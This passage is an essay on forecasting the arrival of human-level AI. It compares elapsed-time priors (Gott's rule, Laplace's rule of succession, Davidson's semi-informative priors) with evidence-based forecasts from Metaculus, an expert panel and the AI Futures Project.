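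With the total number of people held fixed, our birth rank is not evidence about when AI will arrive. Suppose there are two possible histories, each with 10^24 people, and AI arrives this century in one and after 10^15 births in the other. The chance of having our rank is 1 in 10^24 in both, so SSA doesn't favour the later date. An early arrival would be improbable only if we assumed in advance that AI was equally likely to arrive at any point in the sequence of births. This is a strange assumption about technology, because it implies that humanity will almost certainly spread to other stars, and remain there for a very long time, before anyone builds human-level AI.

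A time can also be decisive without being influential in MacAskill's sense. He imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the course of history but had no way of knowing it, and so could not have used the moment to do good. People who build AI without understanding how to affect what it does might be in the same position. Even someone who is certain that we are not unusually influential could therefore expect AI to arrive soon.

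## Forecasting AI from how long it has not arrived

Our birth rank gives no date for AI, but we can apply the Copernican principle to the history of AI research. The field dates from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and by 2026 researchers had worked for 70 years without building human-level AI. If 2026 is a typical moment in the wait for human-level AI, those 70 years are evidence about how much longer the wait will last.

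### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist Richard Gott set out the method in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Suppose you come across something at a random moment in its existence. Call the time it has lasted t_past and the time it has left t_future. The fraction of its life that is over,

r = t_past / (t_past + t_future),

is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so it lies between 1/40 and 39/40 with 95% probability. Since t_future = t_past × (1/r − 1), this is the same as

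t_past / 39 < t_future < 39 × t_past.

More generally, the chance that its remaining time is at least Y times its present age is 1/(1 + Y). When Y = 1, the chance is one half, so the median remaining time equals the present age.

As Ord (2023) recounts in *The Lindy Effect*, Gott first used the method in 1969 at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He gave it a 50% chance of lasting another 2.7 to 24 years (a third of its age to three times its age), and it fell 20 years later. He also applied the method to our species, taking its age as 200,000 years, and predicted with 95% confidence that it would last another 5,100 to 7.8 million years. This calculation uses only the species' age, not birth ranks.

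For AI research, t_past is 70 years. The median wait is another 70 years, and the 95% range runs from 1.8 to 2,730 years. The chance of arrival within ten years is

1 − 1/(1 + 10/70) = 10/80 = 12.5%.

These figures illustrate the rule and are not a forecast, because they use no information about AI except one date. They also count any end to the wait, including one in which people give up before AI arrives.

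The forecast depends on the start date, which the forecaster chooses. In 2012 a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the field turned towards the methods it uses now. If we count from then, the wait so far is only 14 years, and the ten-year chance rises to 10/24, or about 42%. Counting from 2022 gives 71%. Counting from the latest breakthrough will always make AI look close, and people choose such dates because they are impressed by what followed.

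### Seventy failed trials

Pierre-Simon Laplace reached nearly the same numbers two centuries ago without assuming a random moment. He asked how likely the Sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. To derive his rule of succession, he treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed at the start that every value of this chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely.

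If each year of AI research is a trial, then after N failures the chance that the next year succeeds is 1/(N + 2). The chance of at least one success in the next m years is

m / (N + m + 1).

With 70 failures and ten years to come, this is 10/81, or 12.3%. That is close to Gott's 12.5% because the two methods are related. Ord shows that Laplace's rule also gives a median wait equal to the time already elapsed, and calls it an exact discrete counterpart of Gott's result.

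The model assumes that the true yearly chance never changes, but its estimate for each coming year falls as failures accumulate, because a long run of failures is evidence that the chance was small all along. Ord extends the reasoning to a chance that grows. If the yearly chance of building AI rises in proportion to the time since 1956, and only its scale is unknown, his formula gives a ten-year chance of 1 − (70/80)², or 23%. This version is at least as reasonable as one with a constant chance, because research effort has grown greatly since 1956.

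### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimated when researchers will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and for no more money. He started from Laplace's rule and found it far too optimistic. With one-year trials, the rule implies that the Dartmouth researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The ten-year figure also depends on the arbitrary choice of trial length. It drops to 83% with two-year trials and rises to 99% with one-month trials.

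Davidson therefore lets the user choose four inputs. The first is the date when serious research began. The second is what counts as a trial. The third is the first-trial probability, which expresses how hard AGI seemed before anyone had tried. The fourth, the number of "virtual successes", controls how fast failures lower the estimate. Davidson usually sets it to 1, as Laplace's rule does. If the first-trial probability is 1/F, the chance of success in the next m trials after n failures is then

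m / (F + n + m − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case F = 2. For yearly trials, Davidson prefers values of F between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as his central estimate. An F of 300 gives a 50% chance that AGI takes no more than 299 years. The table applies the formula to the ten years after 2026.

| First-trial probability | Ten-year chance, clock from 1956 | Ten-year chance, clock from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
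| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12.3% | 40% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The starting date makes a large difference to Gott's rule, but it hardly matters when the first-trial probability is low, because seventy failures barely change the estimate of someone who already expected AGI to take at least a few centuries. Davidson likewise finds that, in his framework, the failures so far cannot alone justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5%. Anyone who gives a lower figure must have expected from the outset that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

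The forecast then depends almost entirely on the first-trial probability, and Davidson calls all his arguments for choosing it fairly weak. One of them compares AGI with other ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to develop. He lists 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. Using that median would make F equal to 76 and the chance of AGI within ten years 6.5%. But a list of completed projects leaves out unfinished ones, so it probably makes such projects look quicker than they are.

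Counting trials by the calendar also gives 1960, when few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2020. As alternatives, Davidson counts a trial each time total researcher-years, or the computation used to develop the largest systems, grows by a fixed percentage. If a trial is a 1% increase, a tenfold increase contains about 230 trials. Davidson expected both inputs to grow quickly, so many trials would fall in the years before 2036. The table gives his estimates of the chance of AGI by that year.

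| What counts as a trial | F = 1,000 | F = 300 | F = 100 | F = 100, clock from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Here F is the yearly first-trial probability, which Davidson converted for the other kinds of trial. He chose 2000 as a late starting date because by about then researchers could afford roughly as much computation as a brain performs. Averaging over the versions and assigning a 10% chance to AGI being impossible, he estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Other choices he found plausible gave between 1% and 18% by 2036.

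### What changes once we know the age

Gott tested his rule on things whose age he knew. On the day his paper appeared, 313 world leaders were in power, and Gott reports in *Space Longevity* that about 95% of them left office within the predicted range. Ord adds that 44 Broadway plays were running that day, and that the 42 that had closed by 2016 all closed within the predicted range.

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that such tests can't support predictions about individual cases. If you sample things at random times, half will be in the first half of their lives. This holds whatever their lifespans, but only as long as you ignore their ages. Suppose you walk into a cinema at a random moment during a two-hour film. You have an even chance of arriving in the first half. If you then learn that the film has been running for 90 minutes, you know that 30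 minutes remain, so the chance that it will run for another 90 is zero, not one half.

To make the point, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his physics department. Under Gott's rule, every dog has an even chance of living to twice its present age. In 1999 Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six dogs over ten years old, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog would die before reaching twice its age. Gott declined, replying that the rule applied to a dog picked at random from the list. All six had died by 2008.

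Ord explains how a rule can pass Gott's tests and still give poor estimates for old dogs. If you estimated that everyone would live as many more years as they had already lived, half your estimates would be too low and half too high, but those for children would be far too low and those for the elderly far too high. The rule is calibrated, but it is accurate only when lifespans, or our beliefs about them, follow one particular distribution.

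The distribution appears when we write Gott's rule in Bayesian form. Let T be the total length of the wait for AI. Start with a prior proportional to 1/T, which makes every power of ten equally likely. If our moment is random, the chance of finding any given age is also proportional to 1/T, as long as T is at least that age. Multiplying the two gives

1/T × 1/T = 1/T²,

and adding this up over all T above (1 + Y) × t_past gives exactly 1/(1 + Y).

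Caves thinks this derivation omits a step. The chance that something is in progress when you happen to look is proportional to its total duration, T. Including that factor cancels the 1/T for the random moment, so the known age only rules out shorter totals. Dieks and Olum used the same cancellation against the Doomsday argument, with people in place of years. Recovering Gott's rule would then require a prior proportional to 1/T², which Caves accepts only when we can identify no relevant timescale.

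Gott's and Caves's methods give very different forecasts for AI. If the total wait is between 70 and 70,000 years, with each tenfold range equally likely before we consider how far into the wait we are, Gott's reasoning still gives about a 12.5% chance that AI arrives in the next ten years, while Caves's gives 1.9%.

Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, defend the core of Gott's idea. They imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and finds one that has been shooting for ten minutes and another that has been shooting for years. The visitor would be much more surprised to see the second stop than the first. They reply to Caves that the 1/T prior can describe things already in progress, in which case it already includes his extra factor. The factor is also unnecessary if you could only have observed the thing while it was in progress.

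That condition roughly fits AI, since few people asked when it would arrive before the field existed and nobody will need to ask once it has arrived. But a longer wait also contains more people who ask. Under SIA, these extra people make a longer wait more probable, which restores the factor, while under SSA they do not. The dispute over Gott's rule is therefore partly the same as the dispute over birth ranks.

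Both sides agree that other information takes precedence over the rule. Monton and Kierland would not apply it to a marriage, because everyone knows roughly how long marriages last. They still expect a couple married for decades to last longer than one married for weeks, but they get this from a prior based on actual marriages.

### Why people ask when they do

Gott gives the example of a wedding guest, who should not predict one minute after the vows that the marriage will be over within 39 minutes. The guest came to see the beginning and so is not observing the marriage at a random moment.

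Interest in AI forecasts has a similar bias, because people mostly ask how soon AI will arrive at times of conspicuous progress. Whether this matters depends on when such progress tends to occur. Monton and Kierland describe a park ranger who takes you to see a geyser shoot purple liquid, which it does only once. The moment is special, but Gott's rule still applies if you have no idea whether such an eruption usually comes early or late in a geyser's existence. With AI we have some idea, since a field is more likely to make striking progress when it is close to its goal.

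If we knew that such progress occurs only in the last quarter of the wait, r would lie between 3/4 and 1. The median remaining time would drop from 70 years to ten, and the maximum would be about 23 years. Counting people instead of years also shortens the estimate. If the number of people asking doubles every five years until AI arrives, three quarters of everyone who ever asks will do so in the ten years before it arrives.

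Both calculations assume that conspicuous progress leads to success, but it hasn't always. In 1974 Moravec expected enough computing power for human-level AI in about ten years. Applied that year, Gott's rule would have given a 36% chance of arrival by 1984, and someone who took the excitement as a sign that human-level AI was near would have given a higher one. We can use the present excitement as evidence only if we know how often progress like today's has failed to produce human-level AI.

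Laplace's rule and Davidson's version of it avoid this bias because they do not assume that we ask at a random moment. They also leave out the AI progress that prompts people to ask. Davidson describes his result as suitable for someone who has been isolated since 1956, receiving only annual updates on the resources going into AI and the fact that nobody has built AGI.

### Forecasts that use evidence of progress

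Most forecasters who follow the field expect AI sooner than any of these priors suggest, though they do not all define AI the same way.

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus collectively gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). Metaculus settles the question by a fixed list of tests, including assembling a model car.

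The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares the panel with other forecasters. The panel's median date is 2050 for AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

The AI Futures Project forecasts several milestones and published its best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, in 2025. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), the project concluded in February 2026 that progress was about two thirds as fast as it had expected, and moved its AGI forecast later, to between 2029 and 2032. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved the project's forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, which is roughly when an AI company would rather rely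 on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. The forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

The table sets these forecasts beside Gott's rule, with the clock starting in 1956.

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Forecast | Gott's rule for the same date |
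|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, early 2026 | AI that passes a list of tests | 50% by 2033 | 9% |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 | AI that beats top professionals at non-physical work, at limited cost | median date of 2050 | 26% |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65% before 2028 | under 2% |

Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. The AI Futures Project's last milestone, AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, is at least as demanding as the panel's definition, yet the project expects it decades earlier. Some forecasts have no definition to compare. Lee points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an investor's annual review, predicts "AGI 2027" without saying what would count as AGI.

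Part of the rest is timing, because the panel answered in the spring and the AI Futures Project relied most on a later estimate by METR. METR judged that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

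The November forecast therefore depends heavily on one uncertain estimate, and the project has changed its forecast twice in a year. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly and call their explanation of the model's error highly preliminary. They also use some figures that AI developers reported about themselves. Their simpler extrapolations mostly put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

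Recent progress also counts against the slower forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in predicting geopolitical events) had underestimated it most. Experts had also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Eighteen months is a short test of forecasts that reach to 2050, but the results don't support the idea that people who watch AI closely exaggerate its speed.

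### When elapsed time should give way

After 70 years without success, Laplace's rule puts the chance of AI arriving in the next year at 1 in 72, and Davidson's central version puts it at 1 in 370. By Bayes' rule, raising Laplace's figure to even odds would take evidence of progress that is 71 times as probable when AI is a year away as when it is not. Starting from Davidson's figure, the evidence would have to be 369 times as probable.

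Moravec's evidence in 1974 was nowhere near that strong. He relied on trends in electronics, and computers would have become faster at the same rate whether human-level AI was ten years away or two hundred. The evidence in 2026 includes measurements of what AI systems can do, such as completing software tasks that take a skilled person two working days. Such results would be unlikely if human-level AI were still centuries away, so they can easily outweigh a prior like Davidson's, which spreads much of its probability over the coming centuries.

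Davidson presented his 8% as a starting point for people to update, and listed as a weakness that it leaves out evidence about how close we are to AGI. In 2021 he thought this evidence would lower his near-term estimates because the best systems were so far from AGI, but the same kind of evidence now raises them.

The results do much less to settle whether human-level AI will arrive in 2027 or 2040. AI might well become able to do two-day software tasks either one year or fifteen years before it reaches human level, and which is more likely depends on whether the trends continue and on how much AI speeds up its own development. Choosing between those dates requires models of progress like the AI Futures Project's, because a prior based on elapsed time gives 2027 hardly more probability than 2040.

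Elapsed time is more useful for estimating how long human-level AI would take if current methods stall. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that current methods lead to human-level AI by 2033, and that otherwise the field will need an idea nobody has had yet. Measurements of today's systems are poor evidence about how long that idea would take. If human-level AI has not arrived by 2033, the wait will have lasted 77 years. Gott's rule then gives an 18% chance that it arrives by 2050, and Davidson's central version gives 4%. The total chance by 2050 is therefore 59% using Gott's rule and 52% using Davidson's version.
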